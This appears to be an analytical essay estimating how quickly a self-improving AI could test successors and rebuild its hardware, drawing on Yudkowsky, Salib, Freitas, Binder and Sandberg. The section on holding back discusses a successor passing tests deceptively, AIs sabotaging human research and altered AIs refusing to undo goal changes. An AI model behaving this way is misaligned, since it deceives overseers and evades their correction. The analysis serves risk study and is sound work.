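A stronger argument for proof, from Yudkowsky, is that small risks add up over many changes. If each change has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving n changes is (1 − p)^n. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per change, the machine has a 92 per cent chance of surviving 80 changes, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000, and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. A valid proof adds no such risk at each step, provided its axioms are true. Proof matters most for changes to the code that represents the machine's goals, because an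 error there could affect every later generation.

### How many tests would it need?

Suppose a successor fails in a fraction p of trials. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3/p trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". For 99.9 per cent confidence, the tester needs about 6.9/p trials.

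The table assumes that each trial takes an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time with one copy | Time with a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 1 hour |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years | 3 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 125 days |

If the machine makes 80 changes and wants a total risk of no more than 1 per cent, each change can carry a risk of about 1 in 8,000. Showing this takes 24,000 trials per change, or about two million altogether. With 1,000 changes, each needs 300,000 trials, for a total of 300 million. The total rises with the square of the number of changes, so a careful machine would prefer a few large improvements to many small ones.

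The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million identical copies solving the same problem provide little more evidence than one. Simulated trials may also leave out something important. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it turned part of the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have shown this was possible.

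A clever successor with different goals might also recognise the tests and behave well until they were over. Then no number of passed tests would be enough, and the machine would need some way to read the successor's goals from its internal workings.

### Which tests take time?

The machine could run many tests at once if each is a separate short task, such as writing a program, solving an equation or responding to a simulated emergency. Adding computers would shorten the total time, down to the time the longest task takes.

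Software can also have faults that appear only after a long time, as with the ageing of materials, and running more copies at once doesn't reveal them sooner. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all electrical power if its generator controllers ran for 248 days without a restart, because a software counter would overflow. A test that ran the software 1,000 times faster than normal would find this fault in about six hours. The machine could speed up tests of a successor's long-term memory or learning in the same way, but not tests that depend on slow events in the outside world.

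Small errors can also pass every test and accumulate. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations and warns that they might eventually damage the machine's ability to judge its next successor. Comparing each new version with a much older one, as well as with its predecessor, might reveal gradual changes. Yampolskiy also suspects that slightly altered code would be easier to prove safe than completely new code.

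If a required test always takes a week, no generation can take less than a week. The machine could partly make up for this by testing several improvements together. It could also test its successor while designing the version after that, but that design would not benefit from the successor's greater ability.

### Would it hold back?

A machine that could not be sure of its successor's goals might decide not to build one. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a smarter successor with different goals would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that it would threaten people. Yudkowsky and Soares take the usual view in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another online supplement to their book, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

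Copying the instructions used in training would not remove the danger. If an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same instructions would compete with it for metal. Training can also produce goals that differ from the instructions. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect them all. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. To give its successor the same goals, an AI would have to find its real goals among billions of numbers, which nobody knows how to do.

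Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to control a successor's goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling an AI's goals. Salib therefore predicts that self-improvement will pause at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The pause would end once an AI solved the control problem. A machine far beyond human ability might solve it quickly, but nobody can estimate how long it would take.

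Current AI systems can explain the danger of building their successors, yet they still help when developers ask. This shows that improvement can continue without an AI wanting it, though it doesn't refute Salib's argument, which is about AIs that plan around their own goals.

Competition could also overcome an AI's caution. Suppose an AI sees a 30 per cent chance that its successor would abandon its goals, but a 60 per cent chance that a rival would take over if it waited. If nothing else matters, it should build the successor. Salib thinks AIs might avoid such a race by showing each other their code, and might even sabotage human research. A machine with no rivals could be patient. If its goals concerned the next billion years, a decade of checking would take only a hundred-millionth of that time.

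Other AIs might not care whether their goals survive, or might care only about finishing their current task. If 100 AIs each had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all would hold back would be 0.6 per cent. Any that went ahead would then become the most capable.

An AI might try to limit the risk by changing itself gradually and undoing any change that altered its goals. Salib argues that the altered AI would want to keep its new goals, so it would not undo the change. The old version could avoid this problem by staying in charge while it tests a separate copy, unless the copy could outwit it.

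The machine could also choose improvements that leave its goals alone. It could make exact copies of itself, though Salib warns that copies with selfish goals would become competitors. Faster hardware looks safer, and Salib accepts that the risk would be relatively low. But he adds that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that thinking much faster might change its priorities. Nanotechnology could remove the need for a conventional factory, and the machine could check that its old software gave the same answers on the new hardware.

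Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimate that a machine could increase its computing power about a hundred billion times with energy captured on Earth, even if it never changed its software.

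## How fast could it rebuild its own hardware?

To gain computing power on that scale, the machine would have to make a vast amount of new hardware. The time this takes depends on how big its factory is and how fast the factory works:

building time = (mass of new hardware / mass of factory) × replication time

Replication time is how long a replicator takes to produce its own mass in new replicators. The formula assumes that a factory can make computers as quickly as it makes copies of itself. A one-tonne factory with a replication time of 1,000 seconds would take almost 12 days to build a 1,000-tonne computer directly. But if it first doubled itself ten times, which would take under three hours, it could then build the computer in about 17 minutes. The size of the first factory matters much less than its replication time.

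### Energy divided by power

A replicator has to supply the energy that goes into its copy. If a kilogram of new machinery takes E joules to make, and a kilogram of existing machinery can use p watts, then:

replication time ≥ E / p

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) uses 100 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg) for E, about the energy in three litres of petrol for each kilogram. This is Drexler's estimate for assembling carbon-rich materials when saving energy is not a priority. The table also gives times for 33 MJ/kg, the minimum energy needed to turn carbon dioxide into diamond.

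| Power per kilogram | Shortest replication time at 100 MJ/kg | At 33 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | about 4 months | 38 days |
| 1 kilowatt | 28 hours | 9 hours |
| 100 kilowatts | 17 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 1 megawatt | 100 seconds | 33 seconds |

Ordinary industrial equipment uses roughly ten watts per kilogram, and a car engine produces about a kilowatt per kilogram. Freitas expects nanomachines to need between 100,000 and a billion watts per cubic metre. At the density he assumes, the top of that range is half a megawatt per kilogram. A replicator that copied itself in 100 seconds would need twice as much, unless its chemistry took less energy.

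Drexler thinks the chemistry might eventually waste only 0.1 MJ/kg, if nearly every step could run in reverse. Freitas knows of no design that would achieve this, and notes that living things use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air. Drexler's lower figure covers only the energy lost as heat. A machine making diamond from carbon dioxide would still have to supply the 33 MJ/kg that the diamond stores, though it could avoid most of this by starting from something richer in energy.

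### How quickly could an assembler copy itself?

Small machines can work quickly because their parts move only short distances. An arm whose tip moves at one centimetre a second crosses ten nanometres in a millionth of a second. In a 2003 debate quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Drexler argued that moving parts a million times smaller could repeat their motions a million times as often. A factory's output per kilogram would rise by the same factor.

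Drexler based his best-known estimate of replication time on the number of atoms in the replicator. He allowed about a million atoms for each arm and 100 million for a simple computer. According to Freitas and Merkle, the parts came to less than 150 million atoms, and Drexler assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. Handling a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Freitas reports that Drexler later calculated about the same time for a molecular factory with several stages of assembly.

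In a factory of this kind, each stage joins small parts into larger ones. Freitas and Merkle describe a version in which each stage doubles the width of the parts, so 30 stages take them from a nanometre to a metre. The last stage takes about 100 seconds and each earlier stage takes half as long as the one after it, so all 30 together take only a few minutes. Drexler's 1992 design was slower. Freitas and Merkle report that it would take about an hour to turn small organic molecules into a one-kilogram object.

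These estimates leave out a lot of engineering. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes how to combine many small programmable fabricators. It criticises earlier proposals, including Drexler's, for giving too little detail to show how practical they were.

Freitas got a shorter time by imagining a replicator that only makes copies of itself. It would have two of Drexler's arms, at four million atoms each, and a simple computer, for a total of at least 70 million atoms. Placing a million atoms a second would take about a minute, and Freitas puts the minimum replication time at roughly 100 seconds. Building new computers would require something more versatile, so Drexler's 1,000 seconds is the more relevant figure.

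Moving the arms 100 times faster might reduce the 100 seconds to one. Freitas considers this probably unachievable, because the arms would waste far more energy, heat up and vibrate more. For example, a sensor ten nanometres across, measuring a tiny force, would give a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature but 16 per cent at 1,000 kelvin. Arms that often misjudged their grip would lose much of the time saved to correcting mistakes.

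Replicators also need to reach fresh material. A clump that can feed only at its edge grows much more slowly than exponentially. Freitas calculated that replicators drifting at ten metres a second would take about 30 days to spread around the Earth from one place, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places. Distance would therefore slow the machine only slightly if it distributed its first replicators widely.

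### Why bacteria cannot double in a minute

The fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, according to Freitas. Part of the limit is how fast ribosomes, the molecular machines that make a cell's proteins, can make the proteins for new ribosomes. In *E. coli*, the proteins in a ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome can add about 20 amino acids a second, so making the protein for another ribosome takes about 375 seconds. New ribosomes can start work before the rest are ready, which lowers the shortest possible doubling time to 375 × ln 2 seconds, or just over four minutes.

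Real bacteria take longer because their ribosomes have to make all the cell's other proteins too. If 30 per cent of their work goes into new ribosomes, the floor rises to about 14 minutes:

doubling time ≥ ln 2 × (time to copy the builder) / (share of its work spent on copying itself)

Assemblers would face the same limit. In Freitas's minimal design, the arms contain only about 8 million of the assembler's 70 million atoms, so the arms would spend almost nine-tenths of their time building other parts.

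Drexler's arm would place a million atoms a second, while a ribosome places about 400, counting about 20 atoms per amino acid. Kinesins, the proteins that haul cargo around cells, take up to 200 steps a second, according to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on protein synthesis. Some enzymes carry out about a million reactions a second, but they repeat one simple reaction on molecules that drift into them, and no known molecular machine follows building instructions at close to that speed.

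Freitas and Merkle compared the replication times of 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposals. The times fit a rough trend, where M is mass in kilograms:

replication time in seconds = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4)

This gives 53 minutes for a typical bacterium and seven months for something weighing a kilogram.

| Replicator | Mass | Replication time |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's minimal replicator (proposed) | 2 × 10^−18 kg | 100 seconds |
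| Drexler's billion-atom replicator (proposed) | about 2 × 10^−17 kg | 17 minutes |
| Fastest bacteria | about 10^−15 kg | 15–20 minutes |
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxons" (proposed) | 20 kg | 4.6 months |
| NASA's lunar factory (proposed) | 100 tonnes | 1 year |
| Freitas's space probe (proposed) | 443 tonnes | 54 years |

Size is only part of the explanation. Freitas and Merkle designed an assembler that would replicate at least 1,000 times more slowly than the trend for living things of its mass. They still think good designs could eventually be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms of the same size, though such machines would use more power per unit of volume.

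### Shortages of elements

A fast replicator could still have to wait for ingredients. If it contains a larger share of some element than its feedstock does, it must process extra feedstock to collect enough:

slowdown = share of the element in the replicator / share in the feedstock

Sulphur makes up as much as 8 per cent of the mass of some diamond-like designs, but only 0.2 per cent of living matter and even less of the Earth's crust. Freitas calculated that a shortage of sulphur could make replication take up to 41 times as long, which would stretch a 1,000-second replication to more than 11 hours. Shortages of other elements could slow replication up to 26-fold for fluorine, 19-fold for nitrogen and 13-fold for phosphorus, although Freitas expects careful design to avoid most of the delay from these three. A planned factory could get its sulphur from a rich deposit, so shortages matter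 more for replicators that use whatever material they land on.

Air is a particularly slow source of carbon. Freitas estimated that a replicator one micron in radius would need about 12,000 seconds to collect enough carbon dioxide to copy itself. If it ran on sunlight, collecting enough energy would take 11,000 to 53,000 seconds. Both times shrink in proportion to the radius, because a smaller machine has more surface area relative to its mass.

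Living matter is a much easier feedstock than rock. About 23 per cent of its weight is carbon, compared with 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust, and it can also be burned for energy. Most rock has already combined with as much oxygen as it can, so it won't burn, and its radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre. A replicator made mostly of aluminium, silicon and oxygen could find plenty of material in rock, but it would have to get its energy elsewhere.

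One reason to be careful with biological comparisons is that many bacteria grow fastest on ready-made sugars and amino acids, which they don't have to make themselves. But organisms that make their own food can also grow quickly. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, typically doubles in one to five days using sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals.

Freitas studied the danger that replicators might consume the living world. A machine that needed only carbon and energy could instead use coal, which by Freitas's figures contains roughly 10 to 20 times as much carbon as all living things.

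### Starting from today's factories

Without assemblers, the machine would have to begin with existing industry. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) sets out three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. Then robots take over the work and build more robots and factories. Finally, nanotechnology replaces the robots.

Forethought used two methods to estimate that robots would at first take about a year to double in number. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so it could in principle replace them in two years. Forethought thinks AI management could cut this to a year or less. Forethought also estimated how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would take five months, but new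 factories and hurried construction would add to the cost, so Forethought again arrived at about a year.

Doublings would then get faster as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times for each doubling of their growth rate, based on experience in other industries. If the first doubling takes a year, the number of robots would be doubling about every week after two to ten years.

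Forethought bases its estimate of the eventual limit on animals that can do complicated things. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is loose, since neither animal has to produce its own food or build a chip factory.

Damon Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses much more detailed data. Binder started with US government tables of what 398 industries buy from each other and how much equipment they need. The idea is simplest with one industry. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and services and requires *k* dollars of equipment, a fraction *d* of which wears out each year. If everything left over goes into new equipment, the growth rate is:

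g = (1 − a)/k − d

With a = 0.5, k = 0.6 and d = 0.1, growth is 0.73 a year, and output doubles in about 11 months. Binder did the equivalent calculation for all industries together, assuming that robots and computers do all the work, and found the mix of industries that would grow fastest. With construction delays and more expensive mining included, output would double every 9 to 14 months.

Today's economy is far from that mix because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore estimates that energy production would first double about four years after full automation, and double again about two years later.

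*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that even large increases in the cost of mining raw materials would slow growth very little, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Oil is the exception, and replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years. But a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy. Electronics uses gold, so the machine would have to find substitutes.

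Binder also considers the possibility that some work would still need people. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because those who had been doing the other tasks could move to the remaining ones.

The estimates from Forethought and Binder are not fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of its methods. The estimates also describe what is physically possible when owners reinvest heavily. The person who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible, but very little about how likely it was.

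*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that redesigning production for robots would cut the doubling time to four to eight months, still using only technology that exists or once existed. Some of the best methods are old. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel than a modern mill, which is a good trade when robot labour is cheap.

Construction delays become more important as growth speeds up. If equipment produces κ times its own value each year, and new equipment takes L years to start working, then:

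g = κ × e^(−gL)

With a half-year construction delay and κ = 2, output doubles in about seven months. Equipment ten times as productive would reduce that only to about two and a half months, whereas the same equipment would double output in 13 days without the delay. To grow faster, the machine would have to shorten construction as well as improve its equipment.

Smaller machines might help with both. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a workshop with everything at a fifth of the usual size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes speed up in proportion to how much they shrink. Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions. The tiny workshop could multiply first and make full-sized goods later. This applies Drexler's argument for small machines to equipment that people could already build.

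### Can solar panels keep up?

Binder also calculated a limit from energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. An economy that runs on the system cannot grow faster than this:

growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they are built to last for decades. Binder designed a panel to last a single year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. A square metre takes about 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours.

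Including batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line brings the payback time to about ten days. After adding the factories that make all this equipment and the time needed to build them, Binder got a shortest doubling time of 16 days for this version of the system. Other versions ranged from 9 to 23 days, and slow transport could lengthen this to about a month. Much of the design relies on assumptions about materials that nobody has yet made on this scale, but even with a threefold error, solar power would still double several times a year.

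The calculation leaves out atomically precise manufacturing, though Binder points out that nanotechnology would also need batteries and power lines if it ran at night or far from its solar panels. If it used all its energy where the panels collected it, the energy required would not by itself rule out doubling in several days.

Several days is still hundreds of times longer than Drexler's 1,000 seconds. Doubling time is the energy needed divided by the power supplied, and this explains most of the gap. At 100 MJ/kg, Drexler's replicator needs 100 kilowatts per kilogram, while Binder's film supplies about 400 watts per kilogram, so each kilogram of replicators would need about 250 kilograms of film. To double in minutes, replicators would need fuel or power from outside, and a large number of them would also have to get rid of their heat.

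### Is molecular nanotechnology possible?

The most famous critic of Drexler's assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C60. In 2001 Smalley argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold several neighbouring atoms in place as well as the one it was adding, and that there is no room for so many fingers because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that an atom might stick to a finger and not come off.

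Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react by ordinary chemistry, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley answered in 2003 that enzymes need water, and that the chemistry of life cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler responded that dry mechanical assembly was a different technology, and that progress was slow because people wrongly believed it was impossible.

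The ribosome shows that Smalley's objections cannot rule out programmed molecular assembly in general. But the fastest estimates assume machines that build stiff, diamond-like parts at a million operations a second, and ribosomes are not evidence that such machines are possible. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what speeds, error rates or energy efficiency such manufacturing would reach.

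In 2023 the physicist titotal reviewed research on diamond-like nanomachines in a post on the forum LessWrong. The field had produced many computer simulations but no diamond structure built atom by atom. A British team led by Philip Moriarty, which won funding in 2008 to try the idea, had got as far as flipping pairs of silicon atoms on a surface. A common reply is that very few people have tried, so the lack of results shows little about what a superintelligence could do. Another is that the first replicators could use proteins or DNA instead of diamond. Both replies are reasonable, but protein or DNA replicators would, at least at first, lack the stiff, fast parts behind the 100-second and 1,000-second estimates.

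Researchers have since built carbon structures mechanically while controlling both where the carbon went and how it bonded, according to a recent paper quoted in an online discussion group post, *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*. This weakens Smalley's second objection, since the carbon came off the tool where they wanted it. These structures are still a long way from a working machine with millions of atoms. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, judged the field to be at an early stage, used mostly in specialised areas and with a literature dominated by old, speculative papers.

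Drexler remains optimistic, and argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has cleared the way for further advances.

### How long would the first replicator take?

Fast doubling cannot begin until one replicator works. A microscope that placed one atom a second without mistakes would need more than two years to build Freitas's 70-million-atom replicator and 32 years to build Drexler's billion-atom version. A thousand microscope tips working in parallel would cut these times to 19 hours and 12 days, if each could build a separate part. But with one mistake per million placements, even the smaller machine would contain about 70 misplaced atoms. Building crude tools first and using them to make better ones would probably make more sense.

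Learning how to rebuild its hardware would probably take the machine longer than the construction. If it had to run 1,000 experiments in a row, they would take almost three years at a day each, or six weeks at an hour each. Nobody knows how many experiments would be needed, or how many a superintelligence could skip.

Expert opinion doesn't narrow this down much. Open Philanthropy found little agreement about whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, how to develop it, or when anyone might succeed. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) describe a common claim that nanotechnology would arrive within a few years of AI taking over AI research, and call for more thought about what such projects require.

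The doublings would take little time by comparison. Starting from a billion-atom replicator that copied itself every 1,000 seconds, the machine would have a kilogram of replicators after about 15 hours and, if energy and cooling kept up, a million tonnes within a day. Even if each copy took ten times as long, the same growth would take ten days, so a delay of several years before the first replicator would account for almost all the time.

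Ordinary industry could grow during that delay. At the pace Binder calculated, energy production would have just doubled after four years and would be roughly 30 times today's after ten. If nanotechnology took two years to develop, the machine would have to rely on something close to today's industry, but if it took ten, robot factories would do most of the early expansion.

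## How much would energy supply and waste heat hold it back?

Replicators could multiply to a million tonnes in a day only if they had enough energy and cooling. If they copied themselves every 1,000 seconds and used 100 MJ for each new kilogram, a million tonnes of them would give off about 100 terawatts (trillion watts) of heat. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* estimates that all human activity produces about 23 terawatts of waste heat. How fast the replicators' heat could escape would depend on the size, shape and temperature of whatever produced it.

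### How big can a hot object be?

A solid ball produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Suppose that each cubic metre produces P watts and that the ball floats in empty space, where it can cool only by radiation. A ball of radius R then produces (4/3)πR³P watts. A surface at a temperature of T kelvin radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8, so the whole surface loses 4πR²σT⁴. The largest ball that can stay at that temperature is the one for which the two amounts are equal:

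R = 3σT⁴ / P

Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future technology, applied this formula to imaginary planet-sized computers in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. He allowed a temperature of 3,600 K, close to the point where even the toughest materials melt. A ball producing 100 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, a density he based on current processors, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. A ball producing heat at the human brain's rate, about 14 kilowatts per cubic metre, could reach a radius of 2 kilometres.

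No present-day processor works at 3,600 K, and the limits depend strongly on temperature because the formula raises it to the fourth power. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the two limits shrink to 14 microns and 10 centimetres, the second of which is only slightly larger than an actual brain.

Fast replicators would produce much more heat than either. One that copied itself in 100 seconds at 100 MJ/kg would give off a megawatt per kilogram, or 3.5 gigawatts per cubic metre if it were as dense as diamond. A solid ball of them would stay below 1,000 K only up to a diameter of about 100 microns, roughly the width of a thick human hair. A single replicator could multiply into a ball of that size in 50 minutes. Its descendants would then overheat unless they spread out or slowed down.

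At first, the replicators can easily spread out to shed heat. A flat sheet that radiates from both faces can be up to 2σT⁴/P thick and any width. For the same replicators at 1,000 K, the maximum thickness is 32 microns. A million tonnes of them would make a sheet of about 8,800 square kilometres, nearly the size of Cyprus.

A thick object can also pump coolant through its interior and use radiators much larger than its own surface. But the pipes take up space, and a bigger object must give them a larger share of its volume. In Sandberg's model, the volume left for working parts eventually grows with the square of the radius instead of the cube. In a ball one kilometre in radius, circuits producing 62 kilowatts per cubic metre could fill less than 1 per cent of the space. Sandberg assumes that running them at 3 per cent of full speed would cut their heat a thousandfold. They could then fill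 86 per cent of the ball and do more computing in total.

Sandberg (1999) explains in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that a compact computer is easier to supply with energy but harder to cool, while a spread-out one is easier to cool but signals take longer to cross it. Replicators that only make copies of themselves need little communication, so spreading out would barely slow them until they had used up the planet.

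### How much heat can the Earth lose?

The Earth is also a ball that cools only by radiation. In his study of replicators that consume the living world, Freitas worked out how much extra heat it could lose at a given temperature:

waste heat allowed = 4πR²εσT⁴ − absorbed sunlight

Here R is the Earth's radius and ε measures how well its surface radiates. Freitas used 0.97 for ε, the value for soot, and 1.75 × 10^17 watts for sunlight. The calculation leaves out greenhouse gases, and with no waste heat it gives a surface temperature of about 281 K. If the surface could warm to 300 K, it could also radiate about 5 × 10^16 watts of waste heat. At 100 MJ/kg, replicators could then build about 5 × 10^8 kilograms (half a million tonnes) of new replicators a second.

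Replicators that doubled every 100 seconds would reach this limit at a total mass of about 5 × 10^10 kilograms. Starting from one replicator, they would get there in about 95 doublings, or less than three hours. After that, they would add roughly the same mass every second, so each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before.

All living matter weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so 17 doublings would remain. These would take less than half an hour without the heat limit, but Freitas estimates they would take about seven months with it. Dividing the mass by the building rate gives four or five months instead. Either figure is thousands of times longer than half an hour.

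Faster replicators would not speed up growth at this stage. Slower ones that took 1,000 seconds to copy themselves would reach the heat limit after about a day, at ten times the mass, and would then add mass at the same rate. Only a higher temperature or less heat per kilogram would raise that rate. The table gives Freitas's times for the last doubling.

| Surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
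|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 °C of warming) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 K | 6 hours | 33 minutes | 100 seconds |

In the last cell, the replicators' copying speed sets the time, because the heat limit alone would allow a time of 20 seconds. Freitas adds that the real surface radiates heat less well than soot, which would lengthen the heat-limited times by about 40 per cent.

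This limit would still allow the machine to build hardware very quickly. With 4 °C of warming, it could build 100,000 tonnes a second, matching the world's yearly steel production in a little over five hours.

Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested three ways in which replicators could spread faster than Freitas calculated. They could break down living matter with cool, water-based chemistry and do the rest at higher temperatures. They could carry heat away from their advancing edge to areas where they had already finished. Or they could cut up living things, turn a tenth of the material into new replicators and store the rest, which would spread the destruction about ten times as fast.

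The first suggestion weakens the limit, because the average temperature could then exceed the boiling point of water. Moving heat around would prevent local overheating, but the heat would still have to leave the planet. The third would worry anyone trying to stop the replicators, but it would not let a machine build more hardware with the same energy.

The oceans could absorb the waste heat from a short burst of building, but the rate at which the machine could pump seawater would then limit its speed. Freitas calculated that burning all living matter would warm the oceans and the upper crust by only about a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly. He did not rely on this, because his replicators sit on plants and soil, surrounded by air, which conducts heat poorly. A planned factory, however, could pump seawater to carry its heat away. Making 5 × 10^15 kilograms of replicators at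 100 MJ/kg would warm the oceans by less than a tenth of a degree. Doing so in one day, with the water leaving the factory 10 °C warmer, would require a flow more than half a million times that of the Amazon.

### Building hardware and running it

Running the new hardware would also produce heat. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) estimated that the Earth could tolerate at most about 10^15 watts of artificial heat without severe damage to its climate. At the power nanomachines typically use, about 10^11 kilograms of them could run continuously within that limit, or 10 kilograms for each of ten billion people. If the machine used the whole 10^15 watts for construction, it would build that much hardware in less than three hours. After that, more hardware would be useful only if each kilogram used less power.

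A machine that did not care about living things could block all sunlight, raising the waste heat allowed at 300 K from 5 × 10^16 watts to about 23 × 10^16 watts. That is only a four- or fivefold gain, or about two doublings.

People might eventually reach a heat limit even without nanotechnology. In an earlier calculation, power use keeps growing by 2.3 per cent a year and the Earth's surface reaches the boiling point of water in about 400 years. Abbot and Malani (2025) examined this calculation in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* and found that a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming puts so much water vapour into the air that the planet cannot cool, might begin after about 300 years.

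They do not treat either date as a forecast, because an economy can also grow by using energy more efficiently. They modelled efficiency gains with the kind of equation Jones used for research, in which β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In their model, the economy reaches the heat limit in under 200 years if β is 1.1, but never reaches it if β is 0.9.

For a fast-growing machine, the 300 years matter less than the number of doublings, which is only about ten. Ten doublings would take a decade if power use doubled every year, or a little over five months at the 16-day doubling time that Binder calculated in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*.

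But solar power would add much less heat than this assumes. The electricity from a solar panel does end up as heat, but the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The limit would then be the supply of sunlight. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 120,000 terawatts and the efficiency of solar cells at about 20 per cent now and about 70 per cent at most. Covering all the land with present cells would supply roughly 7,000 terawatts, which is about 300 times humanity's waste heat, or eight doublings. The best possible cells would add two more doublings.

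Fast growth in energy use on Earth would therefore last only about ten more doublings, whichever energy source the machine chose. Abbot and Malani note that moving industry into space would remove the heat problem.

### Taking Mercury apart

The sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is about 44 doublings above humanity's present waste heat. To capture most of it, the machine would need a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors orbiting the sun. Proposals often use Mercury as the source of material because it is rich in metal and close to the sun.

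In August 2026, a post on LessWrong called *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* argued that replicators could not take a planet apart quickly, even if they worked perfectly. One of its two arguments is about energy. Rock will not burn, fuel for nuclear fission is too scarce, and fusion reactors are hard to build even at the size of a building, so the replicators would have to use sunlight. At Mercury's distance, sunlight delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. Splitting rock into its elements takes about 10 MJ/kg, and a cubic metre of rock weighs about 3,000 kilograms. The depth of rock that sunlight could break down is therefore:

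9,000 / (10,000,000 × 3,000) = 3 × 10^−7 metres a second

That is about 9 metres a year. Mercury's radius is 2,440 kilometres, so the work would take more than 250,000 years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes constant noon sunlight and perfect efficiency, and it leaves out the energy needed to lift the material into space, which is about the same amount again.

The answer changes completely if the machine turns the first rock into solar collectors and puts them in orbit. Mercury intercepts less than a billionth of the sunlight that passes through a sphere the size of its orbit, and collectors could capture the rest and beam the power back. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how long this would take under five assumptions:

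- The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors receive reaches Mercury as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy launches material into space, and the rest goes on processing or is lost.
- Turning material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of the planet is suitable for making them.

Their simulation took Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

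A rough calculation shows why the swarm grows so fast. Each square metre of collector delivers about 3,000 watts to Mercury, of which 300 are used to launch material. Launching a kilogram takes 9 MJ, so this lifts about 1,000 kilograms a year. Half of that becomes new collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so one square metre launches enough material for about 130 more each year. With the five-year delay, the growth formula used for factories gives a doubling time of eight and a half months and about 40 years to complete the swarm. The delay accounts for nearly all of that time, and cutting it to six months would reduce the total to about six years.

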